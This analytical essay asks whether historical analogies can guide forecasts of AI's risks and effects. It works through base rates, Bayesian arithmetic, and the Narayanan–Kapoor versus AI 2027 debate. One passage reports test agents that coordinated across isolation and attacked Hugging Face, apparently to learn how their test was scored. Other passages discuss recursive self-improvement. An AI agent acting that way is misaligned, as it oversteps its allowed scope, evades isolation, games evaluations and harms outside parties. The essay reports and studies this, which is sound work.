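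The list of panics in Lewis's articles has no rule for inclusion and no total, so it's a set of analogies and can't supply a base rate. When he says we should be very sceptical of an AI takeover because many films have had that plot, he is reacting to how strange the idea sounds. His argument about jobs comes closest to a proper outside view, because it draws on many fairly similar waves of automation over two centuries. People feared mass unemployment throughout, and each time new jobs appeared.

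### The promises people remember

Step 1 is the claim that most such promises failed, but people don't remember promises at random. They remember spectacular failures because these make good stories, and they soon stop thinking of a kept promise as a promise. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. That must have sounded as far-fetched as the philosopher's stone to anyone who had lived through an epidemic. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, yet hardly anyone now lists Jefferson's forecast among the promises of limitless power over nature.

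Suppose people made 100 grand promises and kept 20. If later writers remembered 40 of the 80 failures but only 2 of the successes, because the other 18 had become ordinary parts of life, the success rate would appear to be about 5 per cent (2 in 42) instead of 20 per cent.

People also forget dull failures, such as Bolton's idea of lighting bicycles with radium, and this can bias the list in the opposite direction. Unless somebody chose the promises on the list before the outcomes were known, it's hard to say which bias is larger.

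### Attempts to count

One such list appears in *The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It contains 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists score all 100. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, considers his method reasonable.

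The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and on time. For example, nobody lights cities with artificial moons or lives in undersea colonies. But when Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80 per cent of those about computers and communications were right, while no other field reached half. He attributed this to decades of steady improvement in computing. As computing got cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with it, and their discoveries kept the improvement going.

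Less than half is a poor success rate for innovations that the forecasters called very likely, but it is much higher than 1 in 20. The figure of 80 per cent would be too generous for AI, even though AI runs on computers, because most of the 100 forecasts describe particular devices and services, which are much easier to deliver than unlimited intelligence.

An older study that covers more forecasters, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did no better at predicting their own fields than anyone else. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. This counts against treating "AI will change little" as the safe default. It also counts against Lewis, who argues that people are bad at predicting technology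 but confidently predicts that AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

AI Impacts tried to measure how often technology leaps ahead, which is a slightly different question. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on the group's search through 37 technological trends. The team measured each leap by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same gain. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 300 at once, that would count as 150 years of progress.

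Grace found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. These included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, and the first atomic bombs, measured by explosive power for their weight. Another five events delivered between ten and a hundred years of progress. About 32 per cent of the trends studied had at least one leap of more than a century.

A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, reports a "big" leap in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. The paper supposes that a stricter check might confirm a third of those, which would lower the share to 8 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on what counts as a leap and which trends people examine. People searching for leaps are also likely to start with those somebody remembers, which would make leaps look more common than they are.

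These results are good evidence that technology sometimes advances abruptly. They are much weaker evidence about whether promises come true, because a technology can leap ahead on one measure and still disappoint people. The telegraph cable of 1858, for example, stopped working after about three weeks.

So nobody has counted the promises that step 1 is about. All the figures in the next part, including the 1 in 20, are invented.

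### From the base rate to a forecast

Step 3 goes straight from the record to a conclusion about AI and leaves out everything we know about AI itself. Bayes's rule shows how to include it. If people kept 1 promise in 20, the odds that a new one will succeed are 1 to 19. Suppose that working early systems appeared in 90 per cent of the kept promises and 10 per cent of the failed ones. They are then nine times as common among the successes, so seeing one multiplies the odds by nine:

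(1 ÷ 19) × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 9 ÷ 19

Odds of 9 to 19 are a probability of about 32 per cent. For example, if people made 1,000 promises, kept 50 and broke 950, early systems would have worked in 45 of the kept promises and 95 of the broken ones. People would have kept 45 of those 140 promises, which is again about 32 per cent.

In this example the promise will still probably fail, so step 3 still holds. But someone who would ignore a 1 in 20 chance might prepare for a chance of nearly 1 in 3.

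The least certain figure is the 10 per cent of failed promises assumed to have had working early systems. Plenty of failed promises produced something that worked. Herbert Simon's program proved theorems in the 1950s, but Dreyfus complained that AI's early successes led nowhere. If 45 per cent of failed promises had working early systems, seeing one would only double the odds of success, giving a chance of about 10 per cent. But it is hard to think of a failed promise whose early version had hundreds of millions of users. "Working early system" is too crude a description of today's AI, and a more exact one might change the odds by a much larger or smaller factor.

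### From a forecast to the danger

For step 4 we also need to know how often grave harm follows. Suppose it follows 10 per cent of kept promises and 2 per cent of failed ones. Before we look at any early systems, the chance of grave harm is

(0.05 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.024

or 2.4 per cent. Out of 1,000 promises, 5 that people kept and 19 that they broke lead to grave harm. About four-fifths of the danger comes from promises that fail, simply because there are so many more of them. Atomic energy would be one of those 19.

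After we see the working early systems, the chance of success is 9 in 28, and the danger becomes

(9/28 × 0.10) + (19/28 × 0.02) ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6 per cent. If we then became certain that the promise would fail, the danger would fall only to 2 per cent. So step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Whether 2 per cent is small depends on the harm, and an airline that lost one flight in fifty would soon have no passengers.

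The calculation assumes that early systems are evidence about harm only insofar as they are evidence about success. This is probably too simple. A failed promise that produced powerful machines along the way is likely to be more dangerous than one that produced nothing, in which case 4.6 per cent is too low. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Assumption changed | Promise kept, after the evidence | Grave harm, before | Grave harm, after |
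|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| People kept 1 promise in 5 | 69% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| People kept 1 promise in 100 | 8% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Early systems worked in 45% of failed promises | 10% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Failed promises never did grave harm | 32% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Half of kept promises did grave harm | 32% | 4.4% | 17% |

The chance of success depends mostly on the base rate and on how often failed promises looked good early on. The danger depends at least as much on how often kept and failed promises do grave harm, which people who argue from failed promises rarely discuss. Step 4 rests on the unstated assumption that failed promises never do grave harm. If that were true, most of the danger estimated before considering the evidence would disappear. But even a promise that will probably fail would be alarming if half of kept promises did grave harm.

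Nobody knows any of these figures for AI. The rates of harm may be the hardest to estimate, since Wise found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves.

### How much evidence to ask for

The base rate is still a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who promises limitless power, and we can estimate roughly how much. If the odds that the promise is true start at 1 to 19, raising them to even takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if the promise is true as if it is false. If they start at 1 to 4, a factor of 4 is enough. A patent examiner can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without reading the application because it would break a law of nature. Nobody has found such a law against advanced AI, so a sceptic has to look at the evidence.

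Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore the base rate. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that past rates of individual success no longer apply when a model can draft an academic paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. That may be right, but investors in the dotcom boom also said that the old rules no longer applied, as Hanson pointed out in 2008. Anyone who claims an exception has to explain what is different about AI and why that should change the outcome.

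AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* more sensibly treats the frequency of past leaps as a starting point, to be revised with evidence about AI in particular. How far to revise it depends on the quality of that evidence. In the earlier example, the chief executive's announcement raised the odds of AGI by a factor of only 1.125, because he would have been almost as likely to make it if AGI weren't coming. Twenty-five independent announcements like his would be needed to turn odds of 1 to 19 into an even chance, and announcements by rival companies that watch each other closely are not independent. The result of a single difficult test that outsiders designed and ran could easily be stronger evidence than all 25 announcements together.

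## What is new about AI, and does it break the comparison?

People can answer any argument from history by saying that AI has features no earlier technology had. Maya Indira Ganesh and Nils Gilman make a mild form of this objection in an essay for the Rockefeller Foundation. They accept that people need analogies to make sense of something unfamiliar, but argue that each analogy emphasises some features of AI, obscures others and may distract us from what is new. Calls for "an FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines, suggest government inspection. Calls for "an MPAA for AI", after the film industry's trade body, which rates films, suggest that companies can regulate themselves. Ganesh and Gilman point out that both analogies treat AI as a distinct industry, when it is already part of products of every kind.

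Every analogy leaves something out, so to test the objection that AI is unprecedented, we need to know which feature is new, whether any earlier technology shared it, whether today's AI systems have it, and which conclusion from history depends on its absence. People who make this objection usually mention some of five features: AI systems pursue tasks on their own, they are general, they help to build their successors, people can copy them cheaply, and companies train them instead of designing them, so nobody can fully predict what they will do.

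### Acting without instructions

Machines have long acted without anyone watching. A thermostat turns the heating on at night, and in November 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread through thousands of computers much faster than he had intended. But a person had decided in advance what the thermostat and the worm would do in each situation. The user of an AI agent gives it a goal, and the agent works out the steps. Only people and trained animals could do that before, so AI agents are arguably the first technology that can.

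The evidence that AI agents can work this way is now fairly good, though companies exaggerate it. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter that usually plays down talk of superintelligence. They noticed that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, with plenty of examples online, and Google had not reported checking whether the agents copied one. Nor had it released the prompt, the code or the records of the run. Yet they still counted the experiment as part of mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Their judgment is more useful than Google's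 because they were looking for reasons to doubt the claim.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described a more worrying case in August 2026. In July, OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could hack, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

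Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is good evidence that they choose their own means. It is much weaker evidence that they have lasting aims of their own, because they were still working on a test that people had set them, which was about hacking. But it weakens one lesson people draw from older machines, that a machine does harm only when it breaks or somebody misuses it. Unlike any atomic bomb, the agents picked their own target. Rules about who may use a machine, and for what, are less reliable if the machine can get from a permitted task to a forbidden act by itself.

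### One system for many tasks

Electricity was general too, and so is the computer, which can run any program that someone writes for it. AI differs in how little work each new use takes. An electric motor was useless for washing clothes until somebody built a washing machine around it. A language model can translate a letter, explain a rash and correct a spreadsheet without anyone changing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor describe computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. AI seems most fairly described as a higher step on this ladder, which people had already been climbing for decades.

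A difference of degree can still matter. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, but it isn't clear what they would move to if machines took over mental work as well.

That objection weakens the argument that two centuries of automation should reassure us about jobs. New jobs appeared because there was still a lot that people could do and machines couldn't, and we can't learn from the historical record what would happen if that were no longer true. Narayanan and Kapoor think people would move into telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. They cite the sociologist Karen Levy's example of lorry drivers, who also secure their loads, inspect and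 repair the vehicle, deal with customers and do the paperwork. A system that can drive on a motorway doesn't do most of that work. But if AI systems learn to do the paperwork and supervise one another, the remaining work only postpones the problem, and a general technology is the kind most likely to learn those tasks.

Generality also weakens the comparison with alchemy. The alchemists' promise of wealth depended on a single operation, turning base metals into gold, and they produced no gold because that operation was impossible for them. AI could fail in half the areas its promoters promise it will change and still change the rest.

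### AI that helps to build AI

Technologies have often helped improve themselves. Early steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, machinists used lathes to make more accurate lathes, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. In each case, people did the inventing and the machine made their work easier. AI is allegedly different because it will do the inventing too, so that each improved AI produces a better one with less and less human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

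In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, its AI system, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact number deserves some caution. The company looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and did not find one.

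These two results may seem to conflict, but simple arithmetic reconciles them. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it in no time at all, while the rest takes people as long as before. The whole job then takes 1 − *p* of the original time, so the pace rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
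| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, doing that share instantly would raise the pace by only about a third. In practice that work still takes time, though Claude presumably speeds up some of the other 74 per cent too. The lack of a doubling therefore shows that self-improvement hadn't yet transformed the pace of research at a company with strong reasons to want it to, but not that it never will. The table also suggests why people disagree so sharply about what comes next. Going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the pace far more than going from zero to 50, so the future pace depends almost entirely on whether the last few tasks, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, can be sped up.

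Research may also get harder as it advances. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress at the same speed. Fisher and Severini imagine three futures, in which new obstacles multiply faster than new ideas, at the same rate, or more slowly. Only the third leads to runaway growth. AI could easily supply the extra effort if companies can run more and more of it, but nobody has shown that it will produce new ideas faster than new obstacles arise.

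If AI does break the comparison with past technologies, it would most weaken what we can infer from history about timing. Electricity took decades to change the economy, but dynamos couldn't design their own replacements. AI might change the economy faster if it can design better AI.

### Cheap copies

Copying is the least novel of the five, because people have been able to copy books cheaply since the fifteenth century and software since the twentieth. The kind of thing they can copy is new. Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, and so does raising and educating the next one. Once a company has trained a model that can do some of an engineer's work, it can make a second as quickly as it can copy a file. Running the copy still requires chips and electricity, which are expensive in large quantities.

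A country that wanted a second Hiroshima bomb needed another 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the plants that produced it were enormous and hard to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that because of this physical bottleneck, inspectors could enforce limits on nuclear weapons to some extent. They say AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are well known and rivals, especially other countries, can match the best systems within months.

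They overstate this a little, because the chips needed to train a leading model are physical objects that few factories can make, and inspectors could count them. But even inspectors who found every chip would not know which models were running on them, and they could do little about a model that its makers had already released for anyone to download. The comparison with uranium therefore holds better for controlling who builds the most advanced systems than for keeping existing ones from people who would misuse them.

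### Training instead of design

Companies train AI systems without a theory they can use to predict the result. Ali Rahimi complained about this when he compared machine learning to alchemy. Many older products were also only partly understood. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until 1971.

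Aspirin, however, does roughly the same few things in every patient, so a trial with several thousand people reveals most of what can go wrong. A general AI system faces situations that no one listed beforehand. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan answered in May 2026, thinks AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities can emerge without even its developers expecting them. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because OpenAI knew its agents could hack and was testing how well, but had not planned for them to organise.

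Some of the surprises are less special to AI, since hardly anybody foresaw the social effects of cars or social media either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that most observers failed to foresee how many people would take up AI companions, or that chatbots which flatter their users might contribute to delusions. Many people did expect AI to swing elections, but as of September 2025 that had not happened. However, AI's makers also can't fully predict how the system itself will behave, and this has no close precedent. It weakens the comforting analogy with cars and aeroplanes, because a test of an AI system covers a much smaller part of what it might do.

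### The case that AI is normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the most complete case for treating AI like earlier technologies. They call AI "normal" because they think that it is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive over decades. They still expect those effects to be profound, and their definition of "normal" also covers electricity and the internet.

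Their argument depends on separating four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into applications, which individuals and firms then adopt. Finally, the technology diffuses through society as organisations, laws and habits adjust. A breakthrough can make invention very fast without speeding up the other stages.

Electric power is the main example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, factories gained little from electricity. Many owners replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else where it was. The big gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and organising workers differently. Steam also took decades to make a difference. The economic historian Nicholas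 Crafts found that it raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's improved engine, as the IMF (2025) reports. One reason was that industries using steam were a small part of the economy at first. If an industry makes up 3 per cent of an economy and becomes 10 per cent more productive in a year, the whole economy gains only 0.3 per cent.

Safety concerns slow the use of AI further. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" what a doctor had already noticed. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such products slowly. Self-driving cars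 took over two decades because a mistake can kill someone, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game harms no one.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also qualifies claims of record-breaking adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which amounts to assuming that people get about a quarter more done in each hour they use AI. Those figures are two years old, and usage has grown a lot since. But in the McKinsey survey of August 2026, more large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, while no more firms reported any effect on earnings. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well.

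For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm instead of relying on a single barrier to stop one of them. For example, they would improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails, since a model that refuses to write persuasive emails would also refuse many honest customers. They fear that drastic restrictions, designed for a superintelligence that never arrives, would concentrate AI in a few hands and make ordinary harms worse.

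The history of electric factories supports Kapoor and Narayanan's economic forecast much better than it supports their advice about danger, as they acknowledge. In their reply to Thompson, they write that an attacker can use a technology to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the forty years after Edison's power station provide no evidence about that.

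### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and his colleagues on the scenario *AI 2027* replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can type a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT immediately. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also cite the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an update that, they say, nobody had tested. Its owner took it offline briefly, and millions of people continued asking it questions after it returned.

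Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the evidence about doctors in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as typing up dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. They also reported that almost a year after OpenAI released its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The 76 and 12 per cent figures are so far apart that the two surveys must have asked different questions or reached very different doctors, so neither side should rely too heavily on its figure.

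The two teams disagree most about self-improvement. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and think it will then be able to overcome most of the obstacles on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. They see no reason why a machine must take two decades to learn to drive when a teenager learns in a few months. Both teams expect progress to be gradual, but Alexander and his colleagues don't find this reassuring, since even Mount Everest's slopes are gradual a millimetre at a time and are still dangerous to ski down.

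Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of the obstacles are outside the AI system. Improving its own design won't let a system make a drug trial finish sooner, change a law or persuade a hospital to reorganise. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Their argument is strong for medicine, law and driving. It is weakest for AI research, where the company that develops the system is also the first to use it, needs no regulator's permission, and employs some of the world's most skilled users. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the underlying assumption that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. That may be false if a system that becomes excellent at programming also gains general skills, such as planning, that help it in other fields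 without much feedback from the outside world.

Anthropic's figures partly support both sides. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, whereas factories needed forty years to adapt to electricity. But the pace of progress did not double, which is what one would expect if most of the bottlenecks were elsewhere. The same figures a year from now should be more informative than more essays.

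A third position is that AI may spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. In the LessWrong version, *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger calls it a non sequitur to go from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies". The blogger is right about the logic. Farming took thousands of years to spread and changed almost everything about how people lived. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably answer that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They describe their central claim, that benefits and harms come from deploying AI and leave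 people many chances to intervene, as almost a tautology. But a claim that weak doesn't establish how slow the effects will be, and for that they still need the comparison with electricity.

Alexander and his colleagues also draw on history when it supports their case. They recall that in early March 2020 some people expected a pandemic because infections were growing exponentially, while others thought it unlikely because pandemics are rare. The first group was right. Alexander and his colleagues admit that they could be accused of choosing a favourable example, and mention the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The warning about Covid was better than the one about the comet because doctors could already see the virus passing from person to person. The equivalent for AI would be clear signs that each generation of systems was speeding up the development of the next.

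### Both camps assume something about history

Fisher and Severini think the dispute is about history. If they are right, each side can learn from a failed forecast. Henry Adams's prediction of infinitely fast progress by 2025 is a warning to optimists about growth. People who expect growth to level off can learn from Theodore Modis's S-curve, which put a ceiling of 72 per cent on American internet use. Use has since passed that ceiling, though Modis had said the figure was only notional.

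It is easy to see how two careful people can make opposite mistakes, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like endless exponential growth. In the standard version of the curve,

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *s*)

where *r* is the growth rate at the very beginning and *s* is the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose something starts out growing at 40 per cent a year. When it has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, it is still growing at 39.6 per cent, and no real data are precise enough to reveal the difference. Halfway up, growth has fallen to 20 per cent, and at nine tenths of the ceiling it is 4 per cent. Anyone who looks only at the early figures can't tell whether the ceiling is ten times higher or a thousand times higher. And a slowdown may be only a pause before a new use, such as the smartphone, raises the ceiling, as may have happened to Modis.

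*AI 2027* assumes that AI's abilities will keep growing as they have recently for long enough that self-improvement takes over. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that organisations will adapt to AI about as slowly as they adapted to electricity. Both assumptions are reasonable, and better curve-fitting won't settle which is right. Knowing what causes the growth and what might stop it helps. Modis, for example, might have done better by asking why a quarter of the population would never want to go online.

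### Doesn't every generation think its technology is unprecedented?

People made great claims for the novelty of the telegraph, the aeroplane and the internet, but each time life went on in a form their grandparents would have recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss claims about AI's novelty as the latest example. They thought that any change people are living through feels bigger than the ones they are used to, which is a common bias.

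In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor partly changed their minds. In the 1990s, someone who heard about the internet had to wait until a computer became affordable, and then used a slow connection to visit the few websites that existed. These delays gave people time to learn. A new AI ability reaches hundreds of millions of users on the day of its release, and each of them has to decide straight away whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this immediate access has made diffusion only slightly faster but has made it feel dramatically faster.

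The objection that every generation says the same is a fair reply to someone whose only evidence is a feeling that this time is different, but it doesn't answer someone who names a new feature and shows that it exists. People who said in August 1945 that no single bomb had ever destroyed a city before were right, despite the long history of exaggerated claims about new weapons. Every new technology is also unprecedented in some way. Before the electric telegraph, a detailed message usually travelled no faster than the person carrying it. The telegraph changed that, but this didn't mean that people could learn nothing about telegraph companies from how canal companies had behaved.

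### Which differences matter

Bartha requires an analogy to have a connection between the similarity and the conclusion, so a new feature defeats the analogy only if it interferes with that connection. Electricity changed factories slowly because their owners had to rebuild them. Being able to copy AI easily doesn't affect this kind of delay, since a hospital with a thousand copies of a model still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Self-improvement might affect it, but only if AI systems became able to make such organisational changes themselves or make them unnecessary.

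Some comparisons still hold despite all five new features of AI. The lesson of John Keely's motor, to distrust a promoter who controls every demonstration, applies just as well to an AI system that is general, autonomous and easy to copy. If anything, it applies more strongly to a system that its own makers can't fully predict, because even an honest promoter may be mistaken about it. Other comparisons are weak regardless of what is new about AI. For example, the argument that AI will fail because alchemy failed gives no reason to link the size of a promise to its failure.

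When something new about AI breaks an analogy, we lose a reason to believe the analogy's conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. If past automation is no guide to AI's effect on jobs, that doesn't mean the jobs will disappear. People who think AI is dangerous sometimes show that a reassuring precedent doesn't apply and then treat the danger as established, when they have only shown that the question is open.

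Novelty alone also doesn't make a technology dangerous. Surgical anaesthesia had little precedent when dentists and surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and although it killed some patients, it spared far more people agony. AlphaZero is trained, easy to copy and so hard to predict that grandmasters study its games for ideas, but all it can do is play board games. An AI agent with access to a company's computers may share all of those features, but it is more dangerous because of what it can access and what it tries to do with that access.

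## How well do people reason from historical analogies when this is tested?

A good precedent doesn't help people who overlook it, or who notice it for the wrong reasons. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people choose and use precedents, mostly in foreign policy, crime and construction. People generally did poorly with unaided judgement and somewhat better with a few simple procedures. Hardly any of these tests concern AI, whose risks have to be judged far ahead, with few comparable cases and no quick feedback, so any given result may not carry over.

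### Irrelevant similarities

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich ran three experiments for *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players. They rated players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position, even though judging players was part of their job.

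In the third experiment, 42 political science students gave advice on an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. Gilovich varied details that had no bearing on what to do. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. These details recalled the Second World War and the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version favoured a more forceful response.

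The name of a meeting room has no connection with whether intervention will work, so this similarity fails the first of Bartha's requirements. The experiment shows that irrelevant details can sway people, but it had only 42 students, whose advice had no consequences, and it didn't measure how often such details sway officials. Irrelevant similarities could easily sway people's judgments about AI too. Someone who calls an AI project a "Manhattan Project" brings the bomb to mind before giving any reason to think the two are alike, and no quick result will correct that impression.

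### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used government records and interviews to study why President Lyndon Johnson sent large numbers of American troops to Vietnam in 1965. He argued that officials used analogies to define the problem, judge what was at stake, and compare the options' chances of success, morality and risks.

Munich suggested that giving way to an aggressor would lead to a bigger war later. Korea, where the United States had fought from 1950 to 1953, suggested that intervention could save a southern state from a communist northern one. But China had entered that war when American forces advanced towards its border, so Korea also suggested that the United States should not push North Vietnam too hard. Khong thought these lessons explained why Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops in South Vietnam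 rather than withdrawal or a much heavier attack.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred the analogy of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. In October 1964 he listed ways South Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea, the Americans had a United Nations mandate, the southern government was stable, and the war began with an open invasion instead of a slow infiltration. These differences all affected whether intervention would succeed. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, replied by listing differences between France in 1954 and the United States in 1965, such as how divided and war-weary the French had been. Each side listed differences to attack the other's analogy, after it had already chosen its own.

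A sceptic could say that Johnson's officials made their decision first and then used history to justify it. Khong answered that they used the same analogies in secret meetings, where they had no public to win over. This supports his case but doesn't settle it, because officials also need to persuade each other. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) still describes the effect of analogies on policymakers' own views as contested.

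Khong concluded that officials tend to choose precedents for superficial similarities and to keep using them despite contrary evidence. According to Blair and colleagues, the historian Ernest May had similarly found in 1973 that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it is relevant. However, people study Vietnam because it went badly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers opposed a surprise air strike by comparing it with Pearl Harbor. Kennedy chose a blockade, and the crisis ended without a war.

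This evidence comes from decisions that, like those governments face over AI, had few precedents and high stakes. But there was no comparison group, so we can't know what Johnson would have done in 1965 if the Korean War had not happened.

### Asking experts for several analogies

Two forecasting researchers tested whether a procedure could improve matters. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, including a strike threat, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. One group simply gave a forecast. The other followed a procedure with five steps:

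1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the conflict, if possible with a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who probably know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
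5. The administrator applies a fixed rule to get a forecast. In this study, the forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

In the last step, the expert no longer controls the forecast. Green and Armstrong suspected that people otherwise find one analogy that supports the forecast they already favour, and then stop looking. They cite American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine because a similar port at Milford Haven in Wales seemed safe. Critics said that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

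Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, the working-paper version of the study, report the share of correct forecasts for each conflict.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports pay dispute | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
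| Factory investment | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Retail arrangement | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The experts who forecast without help barely did better than chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from the pay dispute and the dam. Without those two, average accuracy would be 36 per cent for structured analogies and 31 per cent for unaided experts. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with other people didn't help.

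Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any as unaided. These experts did slightly better than the other unaided ones, so this made the procedure look a little worse. The 60 per cent figure is harder to interpret. People who had lived through a similar conflict may have forecast well because of that experience, and the second analogy may have added nothing.

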